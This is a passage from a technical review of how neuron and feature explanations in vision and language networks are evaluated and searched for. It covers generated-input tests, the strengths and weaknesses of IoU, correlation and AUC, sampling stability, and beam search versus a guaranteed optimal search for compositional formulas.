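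Gur-Arieh and colleagues later ran both kinds of test on thousands of units. To test the input side, a language model used a unit's description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. To test the output side, they amplified the unit while the model continued open-ended prompts, and did the same with two random units. Another model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

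A unit can be described by the inputs that activate it most or by the words it promotes. For neurons in a Llama model, the input-based descriptions passed the input test 85.6% of the time, against 71–74% for the output-based ones. For directions in the activation space of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, the output-based descriptions did better on the output test, passing 55–57% of the time against 49.2% for the input-based ones. Combining the two sources generally gave the best results on both tests.

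The gap may also depend on the layer. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that in early layers, the words read from a unit's output weights often resemble the inputs that activate it. In late layers, these words match the unit's effect more closely. In middle layers, neither the words nor the inputs reliably describe that effect.

A compositional formula can be completely right about what activates a unit and still be useless for predicting how the unit affects the network's output. Output-based tests therefore check a different claim from tests of what activates the unit. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) ranks output-based tests as the most rigorous, which is a bit misleading for compositional explanations.

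### Generating pictures from a description

Language models can write new test sentences, and image generators can make new test images for vision networks. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses generated images to test whether a unit responds to the concept in its free-text description. An image generator makes 50 pictures from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the concept. *CoSy* then uses two scores to compare the unit's average activation on each picture with its activation on ordinary photographs.

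- AUC is the chance that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random ordinary one. A description with no connection to the unit should get about 0.5.
- Mean activation difference is the gap between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation on the ordinary photographs.

Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on output units, whose correct labels are known. Across four networks, the correct labels averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged 0.44–0.49. The units responded slightly more to generated pictures than to real ones of the same class, but the two distributions of responses overlapped heavily.

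They then compared three explanation methods on 50 hidden units from each of six networks. MILAN, which writes captions for the regions that excite a unit, had average AUCs of 0.44–0.65, not much better than guessing. CLIP-Dissect, which matches a unit's images to a list of words, had 0.78–0.95. INVERT, which can build logical formulas from whole-image labels, had 0.73–0.96, but it has an advantage here because it also chooses its labels by AUC.

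A high score means that typical pictures of the described thing activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do. It doesn't show what else activates the unit, and the test tends to favour labels that are too narrow. The test alone doesn't solve the planes-and-sky problem either, because a generator prompted for a plane will probably draw one in the sky. But the problem is easy to solve by also generating a plane in a hangar and an empty sky. A low score may occur because the generator drew the description badly. MILAN's descriptions included "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard to draw.

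Kopf and colleagues limited INVERT to one concept per label, so they did not test any formula with several concepts. Testing a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" would call for separate pictures of non-blue water and non-blue rivers, all of which should activate the unit, and pictures of blue water, which should not. A single average over all the pictures could hide the fact that one of the concepts has no effect on the unit.

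Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, presented SIEVE, a method that uses generated pictures in its search for an explanation.

1. Keep a unit only if its 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times its median, which suggests a clear preference for something.
2. Take the 20 images that activate it most, crop them to the most active region, and group the crops by appearance. (The 2023 method clustered activation values instead.)
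3. For each group, pick the two best-matching phrases from a fixed list.
4. Generate pictures from each phrase and measure the activation rate, the share of pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the probing images do.
5. Discard phrases whose rate is below the average.

Unit 162 in a ResNet-18 shows why it is useful to test explanations. The images that activated it most suggested two explanations, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the beards activated the unit 26% of the time, while pictures of the coat activated it 98% of the time.

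Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86.3% for a ResNet-50, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this lead comes from step 5, where they discard low-scoring phrases and recompute the mean. If three phrases have rates of 90%, 80% and 40%, the mean is 70%. Dropping the last one raises the mean to 85%, though no phrase has become more accurate. Without this verification step, SIEVE's mean is 72.9%, a fairer comparison with 57.9%. The comparison may still favor SIEVE, since step 1 removes the units that are hardest to describe. Ji and colleagues could have filtered with one batch of pictures and reported the rate on another.

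The rates also depend on how well the generator can imitate the network's usual inputs. SIEVE's mean was 75.5% for a network trained on satellite images and 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes.

SIEVE uses phrases rather than logical formulas, although several verified phrases for one unit are close to a list joined by OR. A high rate supports each phrase on the input side, but only for the unit's strongest activations, and it doesn't show whether the list is complete.

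Ji and colleagues also ran a small test of how individual units affect the network's output. Unit 39 in the ResNet-50 responds mainly to cats' eyes, and switching it off reduced the network's accuracy mostly on cats and their relatives. This fits the unit's description, and they saw a similar pattern in a second network, but a few examples can't show how often descriptions predict what a unit is for.

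The result of switching a unit off can also depend on the method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with replacing their activations by values from other inputs, and the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Other parts of a network can also compensate for a missing unit, so a unit that the network normally uses may look unimportant. An output-side test of a formula would therefore need more than one kind of intervention, and would probably need to intervene on groups of units as well as single ones.

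## Which scores can tell a right explanation from a wrong one, 2025

Raters who look only at a unit's most active patches are measuring recall, while Kopf and colleagues scored descriptions by AUC and Huang and colleagues used F1. A description can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. In 2025 Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by making correct explanations worse on purpose and checking whether each score fell. Only five of the scores passed.

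### Two lists of numbers

Almost every test of what activates a unit compares two lists, each with one number per input. The first list holds the unit's activations. The second holds the presence of the concept, usually 1 for present and 0 for absent, or a fraction if raters disagree. Oikarinen and colleagues call this framework NeuronEval and fitted 19 earlier evaluation methods into it. The methods differ in four ways:

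- the score that compares the two lists;
- the source of the second list, which may be human raters, a labelled dataset, a model's guesses or the prompts for generated pictures;
- the size of an input, which may be a whole picture, a pixel or a word;
- the choice of inputs, which ideally excludes those that the search used to find the explanation.

For compositional explanations, each pixel is an input, the second list is the formula's mask, and the score is IoU. For GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, the second list holds the activations a language model predicted from each description, and the score is correlation. In the generated-picture test, the second list has a 1 for each generated picture and a 0 for each ordinary photograph.

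Output-side tests don't fit the framework because they measure what the unit does to the network's answer. Tests that compare the wording of a description with a "correct" one written by people don't fit either. Oikarinen and colleagues distrust these comparisons anyway, because a unit that responds to several things may have no single correct description.

### A unit for pets

The example has six pictures, in this order: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. A unit that responds only to pets is active on the first three.

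| Label | Concept list | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Dog" covers two of the three active pictures, so its recall is 2/3. The unit is active on both pictures that "dog" covers, so the precision of "dog" is 1. "Animal" ties with "pet" for perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" tie with "pet" for perfect precision. Only IoU ranks "pet" above every other explanation.

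### Deleting and adding labels

The two checks turn this example into a procedure that works for any unit with a known correct concept.

1. In the missing-labels check, remove each of the concept's labels with a probability of one half. The explanation is now too narrow.
2. In the extra-labels check, label random inputs until about twice as many have the concept. The explanation is now too broad.

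A usable score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and recorded the share of units for which it fell by more than 0.001. They did this for real units in eight settings, including output units, hidden channels and two language models, and for simulated ideal units that fire exactly when the concept is present. The simulated concepts ranged in frequency from one in two inputs to one in 10,000. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in all four columns below.

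| Score | Labels halved, real units | Labels halved, ideal units | Labels doubled, real units | Labels doubled, ideal units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% | fails |
| IoU | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | passes |
| AUC | 95.0% | 100% | 59.2% | 60% | fails |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 60% | 100% | 100% | fails |
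| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | passes |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 100% | 60.3% | 43.6% | fails |

AUC is the chance that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random inactive one, counting ties as half. Inverse AUC swaps the roles of activations and concept values, so it is the chance that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it. The generated-picture test uses inverse AUC. The other two scores that passed are cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

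Removing labels lowered precision for about half of the real units. Chance would produce the same result, because a random half of a concept's labels has, on average, the same precision as the whole set.

IoU and F1 did much worse than their averages in the output layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, where halving the labels lowered both scores for only 57% of units. The cause was probably a cut-off that left very few inputs counted as active. If a unit is active on 100 inputs and a label covers those and 1,900 others, IoU is 100/2,000, or 0.050. After the label is halved, IoU is about 50/1,050, or 0.048. When a label is much larger than the unit's mask, IoU is nearly the same as precision and, like precision, barely changes when labels are deleted. This could matter for image formulas, because the 2017 threshold leaves only 0.5% of pixels in a unit's mask and many concepts cover far more.

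Real mistakes are rarely random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the checks with concepts from WordNet. They replaced a class with the smallest category above it, or a category with its largest subclass. IoU fell for 99.8% of units in the first case and 91.6% in the second, almost the same as with random labels. Recall still never detected a label that was too broad.

### Why rare concepts defeat some scores

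Suppose ten of 10,000 pictures show a dog, and a unit is active on exactly those ten. Someone then mistakenly labels ten other pictures "dog" as well, so half of the "dog" labels are wrong. Accuracy, the share of pictures on which the label and the unit's activity agree, drops from 1 to 0.999, and AUC drops to 0.9995. But IoU drops to 10/20 = 0.5, F1 to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71.

Accuracy and AUC hardly change because the thousands of pictures with no dog and no activity raise both scores. If 1,000 of the pictures showed dogs, the same doubling would lower accuracy by 0.1, which would be easy to see. IoU and F1 leave out pictures that are neither active nor labelled. Correlation includes them, but it is based on how far each value lies from the average, so a match between two rare events raises it a lot.

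Most concepts are rare enough for this to matter. Each ImageNet class, for instance, appears in 0.1% of the pictures. More scores passed on a set of bird photographs, for which Oikarinen and colleagues kept only concepts present in at least 5% of the pictures.

### Tests that leave inputs out

Recall is popular in rating studies because it takes little work to measure. Raters need to see only the pictures that activate the unit, and nobody has to look for the concept in other pictures.

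Top-and-random sampling was meant to be a compromise. The version that Oikarinen and colleagues tested takes 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random from the whole dataset. The random 25 rarely include an input that the label wrongly covers, so the score behaves like recall and favours labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 for descriptions that had very high correlations on such samples.

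*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines units from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that split a layer's activity into many directions, few of them active at once. Eight units had explanation scores above 0.9 but stayed inactive on every new text that a language model wrote to resemble the texts that activate them. The way the generated texts began may explain three of these cases, but the other five look like real failures.

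Generated inputs cause the opposite bias. A test that generates 50 pictures of dogs counts every ordinary photograph as having no dog, although some do show dogs, so some dog labels are missing. Researchers use scores that missing labels don't affect, such as inverse AUC and the mean activation difference, but those scores also can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. Kopf and colleagues validated their test by comparing correct explanations with random ones, which would not reveal this problem.

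A search that maximises such a score tends to find narrow formulas. INVERT, introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), searches for the formula with the highest inverse AUC. Without a minimum on the share of pictures a formula must cover, the highest-scoring explanation was typically a single ImageNet class. For one ResNet-18 unit, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covered 0.3% of the pictures and scored 0.96. With a minimum of 1%, the search returned a formula about public transport and motor vehicles that scored 0.82. The user has to choose the minimum, so the score alone doesn't determine how broad the unit's concept is.

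One remedy is to combine tests with opposite biases. Huang and colleagues measured precision on generated text and recall on existing text. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) likewise pairs tests that penalise broad descriptions with tests that penalise narrow ones. Practice in 2026 is mixed. *LINE*, a labelling method for vision networks, uses the two scores from the generated-picture test, while *Contrastive Semantic Projection* adds a correlation on real pictures.

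The other remedy is to sample inputs unevenly and correct for it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* to make correlation affordable for a study with human raters. Having three people label every picture would cost about $600 for one unit and one explanation. Instead, they showed raters 90 pictures, mostly ones where the unit's activation and an automatic guess at the concept were both far from average. They gave less weight to answers about pictures that were more likely to be chosen. This needed about a thirtieth of the labels that uniform sampling would.

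Raters also mislabeled about 13% of pictures. For a concept present in one picture in a thousand, that error rate would produce about 150 false labels for every true one. The team therefore combined the raters' answers with the automatic guess, which cut the cost to $0.72 per explanation.

### Units whose function is known

The two checks show whether a score reacts to an error, but not how well it can be used to pick the right explanation from many. To test that, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function is known. These were mostly output units, since the unit for "goldfish" is supposed to respond to goldfish.

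They paired every unit with every concept, scored the pairs and ranked them from highest to lowest. The result is the ranking's AUPRC, which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one and close to 0 for random guessing. The first column below averages ten settings. The other two come from one ImageNet network, first with its 1,000 classes and then with 400 broader categories added as both units and concepts.

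| Score | Average of ten settings | 1,000 classes | Classes and categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.812 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 |

When the candidate labels are only the 1,000 classes, nearly any score can pick the right one, because the wrong labels name unrelated things. Recall does far worse once the candidates include broader categories, because "animal" covers everything that activates a goldfish unit and so scores at least as high as "goldfish". Unrelated wrong labels alone are therefore a weak test of a score. Compositional searches have the harder task, because most of the formulas they compare overlap heavily.

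The ranking behind IoU's 0.814 mixes pairs from different units, so a score loses points if a wrong label for one unit outranks the right label for another. The 0.814 therefore doesn't mean that IoU picks the wrong label 19% of the time. A search for one unit's formula depends only on the order within that unit, so the averages probably understate how well IoU works for that search.

Cosine similarity came second with 0.867, but it depends on a unit's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of some concept-detecting units, its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, even though adding a constant doesn't change the information in the activations. Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting the averages, so adding a constant doesn't affect it.

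Correlation's lead is also less certain for hidden units, the ones people most want to explain. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that these may differ systematically from output units. On linear probes, weighted sums of neurons, trained to detect concepts such as wing colour, correlation scored only 0.47 and IoU 0.28.

### What yes/no masks lose

Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the activations directly. IoU first applies a cut-off to turn them into a mask, and no single cut-off suits every unit.

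For example, a unit might have activations of 9, 8, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on eight inputs, with a cut-off of 3. One label covers the two strongest inputs, and another covers the two that just reach the cut-off. Both labels have an IoU of 2/4 = 0.5, but the first has a correlation of 0.93 with the activations and the second has 0.02. If the cut-off were 4, the first label would have an IoU of 1 and the second 0.

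F1 needs the same mask as IoU and rises whenever IoU does, so the two rank a unit's explanations in the same order. But their averages over several units can rank methods differently. If one method has IoUs of 0 and 0.50 on two units and another has 0.24 on both, the first has the higher average IoU (0.25 against 0.24) but the lower average F1 (0.33 against 0.39).

### Right and wrong formulas

The two checks correspond to two kinds of mistake in a formula. Leaving out an OR term makes the formula too narrow, as happens when a single label describes a polysemantic unit. Leaving out an AND or AND NOT term makes it too broad, such as when a unit for flying birds is labeled "bird".

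Suppose a dataset of 20,000 pixels has 100 pixels of blue water, 60 of non-blue water and 40 of non-blue river, and a unit is active on exactly the non-blue water and river pixels.

| Formula | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| water AND NOT blue | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| water OR river | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

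Measuring only recall gives no reason to keep "AND NOT blue", and measuring only precision gives no reason to keep "OR river". IoU and correlation penalise both omissions, so IoU was a reasonable choice for Mu and Andreas's search. Recall and precision are still useful alongside IoU, and La Rosa and Gilpin report all three in their open-vocabulary work.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient, and for formulas it is far from sufficient. The extra-labels check adds random inputs to those labelled with the concept. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the dataset is active on about 0.5% of the added inputs, so IoU falls. A formula search instead adds concepts selected from a thousand or more, so IoU can pass the check and still reward long formulas for including weakly related concepts.

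In the crowd-sourcing team's preliminary comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues scored several kinds of explanation by correlation on ImageNet pictures, using a model's guesses about which concepts each picture contained. The comparison offers some independent evidence on explanation length, since the searches based on Broden had used neither this score nor these pictures. For a ResNet-50 layer, single Network Dissection labels averaged 0.124, three-concept formulas averaged 0.140, and sets of five three-concept formulas, one per activation range, averaged 0.151. INVERT rose from 0.187 with one concept to 0.234 with longer formulas.

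Some of the benefit of longer formulas is real, but it is small for the Broden-based ones. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation in a unit's activations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these formulas because it scores whole images and ignores where in the image the unit fires. Broden also lacks the animal species needed to explain an ImageNet network, and a good explanation can't be found with any score if the concept list doesn't contain it.

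No score that compares the two lists can show what causes the activity either, so the problem of planes that always appear in the sky remains.

### How much of a score is luck

A score also depends on which inputs happen to be in the dataset. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on this error. For IoU, let n be the number of inputs that are active, labelled or both, and let K be the number of candidate explanations. With 95% probability, the measured IoU of every candidate is within

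√( ln(2K / 0.05) / 2n )

of its true value. With n = 1,000 and the 1,105 concepts of ADE20k, the limit is 0.07. Allowing three concepts and three operators raises K to about 12 billion and the limit to 0.12, which is more than the average IoU of Mu and Andreas's ten-concept formulas. This is a worst-case guarantee and the usual error is surely smaller. On the other hand, it assumes independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

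When Yan and colleagues simulated a concept present in one input in a thousand, precision (which they call recall) and inverse AUC were much harder to estimate than recall and IoU. Precision depends only on the few inputs that contain the concept. Many scene labels in Broden have only a few dozen pictures, so the precision of a formula built from them may be quite uncertain.

Yan and colleagues also propose a practical check that draws 100 new datasets from the original one, with repeats allowed, and runs the search on each. The user gets the set of concepts that together won at least 95 of the 100 runs. Single-concept labels from Network Dissection were fairly stable. Yan and colleagues didn't try the check on compositional formulas, which have many close competitors and would probably vary more.

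In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in explanation scores for language model units reflects lasting differences between the units. A value near 1 means repeating the evaluation gives much the same result for each unit. For a correlation-based score on a small model, the value was 0.86 when they reworded the explanations but −0.02 when they drew a different random set of activating examples. A score that passes the two checks can therefore still be unreliable on small samples. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so reporting only averages can hide the problem.

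*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a worse problem in one popular test, in which a language model judges whether marked words in a text fit an explanation. The number of marks can reveal the answer, because the texts that should fail had 3.6 marks on average and the texts that should pass had 1.9. A rule given the number of marks in the failing texts, but not the explanation, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text, compared with 83.8% for the language models.

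Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence only if it beats every rule of this kind and drops to their level when the explanations are shuffled between units. In a set of texts without the giveaways, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right explanation and 0.013 when it was given another unit's. Chen showed that the level of a score may mean little, but not that published rankings of explanations are wrong.

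Shuffling explanations between units would be easy to try on formulas, and it would catch explanations that don't distinguish one unit from others, which IoU and correlation miss. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a score computed for one unit can't reveal this problem. In its data, more than 100 units share the label "plural nouns", and all of them could score well. Default labels such as "black OR blue OR grey" also recur across many units, so giving one unit another's default label would presumably change its IoU very little.

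## Searching for the best formula, 2020–2026

IoU penalises formulas that are too narrow or too broad, but the search still has to find the formula with the highest IoU. Mu and Andreas's beam search scores only a tiny share of the possible formulas, and for five years nobody knew how often it missed the best one. In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues made the search much faster without changing its results. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, ICML 2026) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of the permitted kind, and comparing its results with those of beam search shows what beam search misses.

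### Fifteen billion formulas

The version of Broden that La Rosa and Gilpin use has 1,198 concepts. Suppose a formula can't repeat a concept and grows by one concept at a time, with a choice of OR, AND or AND NOT at each step. The number of possible formulas is then:

- with one concept, 1,198;
- with two, 1,198 × 3 × 1,197, or 4.3 million;
- with three, 1,198 × 3 × 1,197 × 3 × 1,196, or 15.4 billion.

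Some of these are repeats, such as "water OR river" and "river OR water", but removing them would still leave more than six billion. A fourth concept would multiply the total by about 3,600.

At 0.005 seconds per formula, scoring all 15.4 billion formulas for a single unit would take about 21,000 hours. That estimate is optimistic, because plain beam search took about 0.11 seconds per formula in La Rosa and Gilpin's runs on Broden. At that speed, the full search would take more than 50 years.

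### How beam search goes wrong

Beam search keeps only the best few formulas at each step, and the number it keeps is the beam width. With a beam width of five, the search scored about 53,800 formulas per unit on Broden, or roughly one in every 290,000 possible formulas.

This works well if the best long formulas extend good short ones, but they don't always. Suppose a unit is active on pixels 1 to 4 and there are three concepts. C covers pixels 1 to 3, A covers 1 to 8, and B covers 1 to 4 and 9 to 13.

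| Formula | Pixels covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1–3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| A | 1–8 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| B | 1–4, 9–13 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| C AND A, C AND B | 1–3 | 0.75 |
| C OR A | 1–8 | 0.50 |
| C OR B | 1–4, 9–13 | 0.44 |
| C AND NOT A, C AND NOT B | none | 0 |
| A AND B | 1–4 | 4/4 = 1 |

A beam of width one keeps C and drops A and B. No single connective improves on C, so the search returns C with an IoU of 0.75. A AND B matches the unit perfectly, but the search never tries it because A and B each score worse than C on their own. "(C OR A) AND B" also covers exactly pixels 1 to 4, but to reach it from C, the search would have to go through "C OR A", which scores worse than C.

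A beam of width two would also keep A and find the answer. But if a fourth concept had the same mask as C, those two concepts would fill the beam and leave A out. A wider beam makes this kind of failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Formulas with AND are especially vulnerable because AND is most useful for joining two broad concepts that overlap only slightly, and broad concepts tend to have a low IoU by themselves.

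### Skipping formulas that can't win

A plain beam search spends most of its time computing the masks of formulas that turn out to have a low IoU. A quick estimate of each formula's IoU can avoid much of this work. An estimate that is never lower than the true IoU is called admissible, and the search can safely use it to discard formulas. Suppose the worst formula in the current beam has an IoU of 0.10, and the estimate for a new formula is 0.08. The new formula's true IoU is at most 0.08, so it can't enter the beam and the search doesn't need to compute its mask.

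La Rosa and colleagues call their estimate MMESH (Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic). For each image, it uses the size of each concept's mask, the number of active pixels in the mask, the smallest rectangle that contains the whole mask (its bounding box), and the largest rectangle that fits inside the mask.

MMESH keeps its estimate from being too low by using the largest possible overlap with the unit and the smallest possible area for the formula. Suppose the unit is active on M pixels in an image. The formula so far covers L pixels and the new concept covers R, and the unit is active on l and r of these pixels, respectively.

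| Connective | Most active pixels the new formula can cover | Smallest area it can have |
|---|---|---|
| OR | l + r, but no more than M | the largest of L, R and L + R − the overlap of the bounding boxes |
| AND | the smaller of l and r | the overlap of the inner rectangles |
| AND NOT | the smaller of l and M − r | L − the overlap of the bounding boxes |

For AND and AND NOT, MMESH makes the area at least as large as the number in the middle column, because a formula can't cover more active pixels than total pixels.

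For example, a unit might be active on 100 pixels. "Bed" covers 300 pixels, 40 of them active, and "lamp" covers 50, 30 of them active. Their bounding boxes overlap by 20 pixels. "Bed OR lamp" can then cover at most 70 active pixels, and its area is at least 300 + 50 − 20 = 330. Its IoU is therefore at most 70 / (100 + 330 − 70), or 0.19. Without the boxes, the lamp might lie entirely on the bed, so the smallest possible area would be 300 and the estimated maximum IoU would be 0.21. If the formula needs an IoU of 0.20 to enter the beam, the search can skip it only by using the boxes. The real calculation adds up these pixel counts over all the images before dividing.

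La Rosa and colleagues tested how much each kind of information helps, using 100 random units and the top 0.5% of activations.

| Information used in the estimate | Formulas scored per unit |
|---|---|
| None (plain beam search) | 39,656 |
| Sizes of the concept masks | 23,602 |
| Overlap of each concept with the unit | 5,990 |
| Overlap with the unit and smallest area (MMESH) | 129 |

The time per unit fell from about an hour to less than two minutes. The average was 129, with a standard deviation of 712, so at least one unit must have needed thousands, still far fewer than plain beam search needs.

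MMESH returns the same formula as plain beam search, because it skips only formulas that could not have entered the beam. It therefore finds the best formula only among those the beam reaches. In the example with A, B and C, a beam of width one would still drop A and B at the first step, no matter how good the estimates were.

### Pixels with one concept and pixels with several

To guarantee the best formula, a search must determine how good a formula could become after more concepts are added. It can then discard a short formula along with every longer formula built from it. La Rosa and Gilpin make three assumptions that earlier work had also made, at least implicitly.

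1. No concept appears twice in a formula.
2. The formula grows by one concept at a time, as in "((A OR B) AND C)".
3. A connective never gives a yes where both sides are a no. OR, AND and AND NOT all meet this condition, but "if A then B" doesn't, because it is true wherever both A and B are absent.

Under the third assumption, every pixel in a formula's mask has at least one annotated concept. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore divide the annotated pixels into those with exactly one concept and those with several, and rewrite IoU as

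IoU = (I₁ + I₂) / (N + E₁ + E₂).

N is the number of pixels where the unit is active. I₁ and I₂ count the formula's pixels where the unit is active, and E₁ and E₂ count those where it is inactive. The subscript 1 refers to pixels with one concept and 2 to pixels with several. The value is the same as before, but the four counts are easier to predict than the mask.

The effect of each operator on pixels with only one concept is completely predictable without computing a new mask. OR adds the two sides' counts together, since no such pixel can belong to both. AND removes all of these pixels, because none has both concepts. AND NOT keeps all those on the left side.

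The pixels with several concepts are harder to count, because the two sides may share any number of them. The search can compute only upper and lower limits on the count, unless the two sides are known never to overlap, in which case the count is exact. La Rosa and Gilpin's conference slides give a small example.

| Pixels | Dog | White | Dog OR White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, one concept (I₁) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
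| Active, several concepts (I₂) | 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Inactive, one concept (E₁) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Inactive, several concepts (E₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |

Suppose the unit is active on five pixels, four of which have several concepts. At best, "dog OR white" covers all five active pixels and three inactive ones, for an IoU of 5 / (5 + 3), or 0.63. At worst, it covers three active and four inactive pixels, for an IoU of 3 / (5 + 4), or 0.33.

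### What a formula could become

The same counts set an upper bound for every longer formula that starts with "dog OR white". If the formula can have one more concept, the bound depends on the connective.

- OR can't remove inactive pixels. "Dog OR white" has at least three of these and may already cover all five active pixels, so the bound stays at 5/8, or 0.63.
- AND NOT could remove the inactive pixels that have several concepts, but not the two that have only one. The bound is 5 / (5 + 2), or 0.71.
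- AND could remove every inactive pixel, but it is certain to remove the active pixel that has only one concept. The bound is 4/5, or 0.80.

So no three-concept formula that starts with "dog OR white" can have an IoU above 0.80. If another formula is already certain to have an IoU of at least 0.85, the search can discard "dog OR white" and its roughly 3,600 extensions without evaluating any of them.

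When a formula has room for k more concepts, the OR bound uses the k concepts that cover the most active pixels in each image and assumes that they don't overlap. A single set of concepts is unlikely to do this well in every image, so the bound is safe but often far too high. It also gets looser as the permitted length grows, and with no limit on length it would approach 1 for every formula and be useless.

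La Rosa and Gilpin use a quick version of the bounds and a slow one. The slow version works image by image. The quick version first adds up the counts over the dataset, so it needs one comparison instead of one per image, but its bounds are looser. For example, suppose a unit is active on ten pixels in each of two images, and each of these pixels has several concepts. Two concepts that sometimes overlap each cover all ten active pixels in the first image and none in the second. The slow version gives a limit of 10 + 0 = 10 active pixels for joining them with OR. The quick version adds the two concepts' coverage, 10 + 10 = 20, and compares it with the 20 active pixels in the dataset, so its limit is 20.

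### The guaranteed search

The search keeps a list of unfinished and finished formulas, each with bounds on the best IoU reachable from it, and always works on the most promising one (best-first search).

1. Count the four kinds of pixel for every concept.
2. Put every concept on the list, with an upper and a lower bound on the IoU it can lead to.
3. Find the highest lower bound so far and delete everything whose upper bound is below it.
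4. Take the formula with the highest upper bound. If that bound comes from the quick version, recalculate it image by image and put the formula back. If the formula can still grow, add all its extensions to the list. If it is finished, compute its exact IoU.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty, then return the formula with the highest exact IoU.

Four starting concepts on La Rosa and Gilpin's slides have upper bounds on IoU of 0.82, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.62, and the highest of their lower bounds is 0.31. At first the search can't discard any of the four, because all their upper bounds are above 0.31. If it then completes a formula with an IoU of 0.70, it can drop the last two concepts, whose upper bounds are below that. With Broden's 1,198 concepts, about 13 million formulas start with each concept, so dropping two would remove about 26 million.

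An exact score also tightens the bounds on related formulas. Computing "(A AND B) OR C" gives the exact counts for "A AND B", which the search uses to correct its estimate for "(A AND B) OR D" and others that start the same way. This corrects 2,000–3,000 entries per unit.

The result is provably optimal because an entry's upper bound is never lower than the IoU of any formula the entry can lead to, and a lower bound is never higher than the IoU of some real formula. The search deletes an entry only if its upper bound is below some lower bound, so every formula the entry can lead to has a lower IoU than some real formula and cannot be the best. Most of La Rosa and Gilpin's proof consists of checking that the bounds have these properties for each connective and for combinations of them.

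In the earlier example, concept A has an IoU of 0.50, but its upper bound is 1, because AND could remove all four of its inactive pixels. The guaranteed search therefore can't discard A before trying "A AND B".

### Running times

La Rosa and Gilpin compared four searches on three probing datasets, with at most three concepts per formula and a beam width of five. Cityscapes has 25 concepts and this version of ADE20k has 847, with no overlap between concepts in either. Broden has 1,198 concepts, which often overlap. The table gives the average time per unit for 50 units of a ResNet-18, on one graphics card.

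| Search | Cityscapes | ADE20k | Broden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 2.8 s | 450 s | 5,929 s |
| Beam search with MMESH | 10.4 s | 38 s | 102 s |
| Beam search with the new bounds | 0.2 s | 12 s | 123 s |
| Guaranteed search | 0.1 s | 91 s | 5,768 s |

On the first two datasets, the guaranteed search computed the exact IoU of only one formula per unit. No pixel in these datasets has more than one concept, so the counts for a finished formula are exact, and the first finished formula to reach the top of the list must be the best.

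Overlap makes the problem much harder. On Broden, the search estimated about 128 million entries per unit, extended 354,000, and computed exact IoU for 47. At the speed of plain beam search, scoring 47 formulas would take about five seconds, so the search uses nearly all of the 96 minutes to compute bounds.

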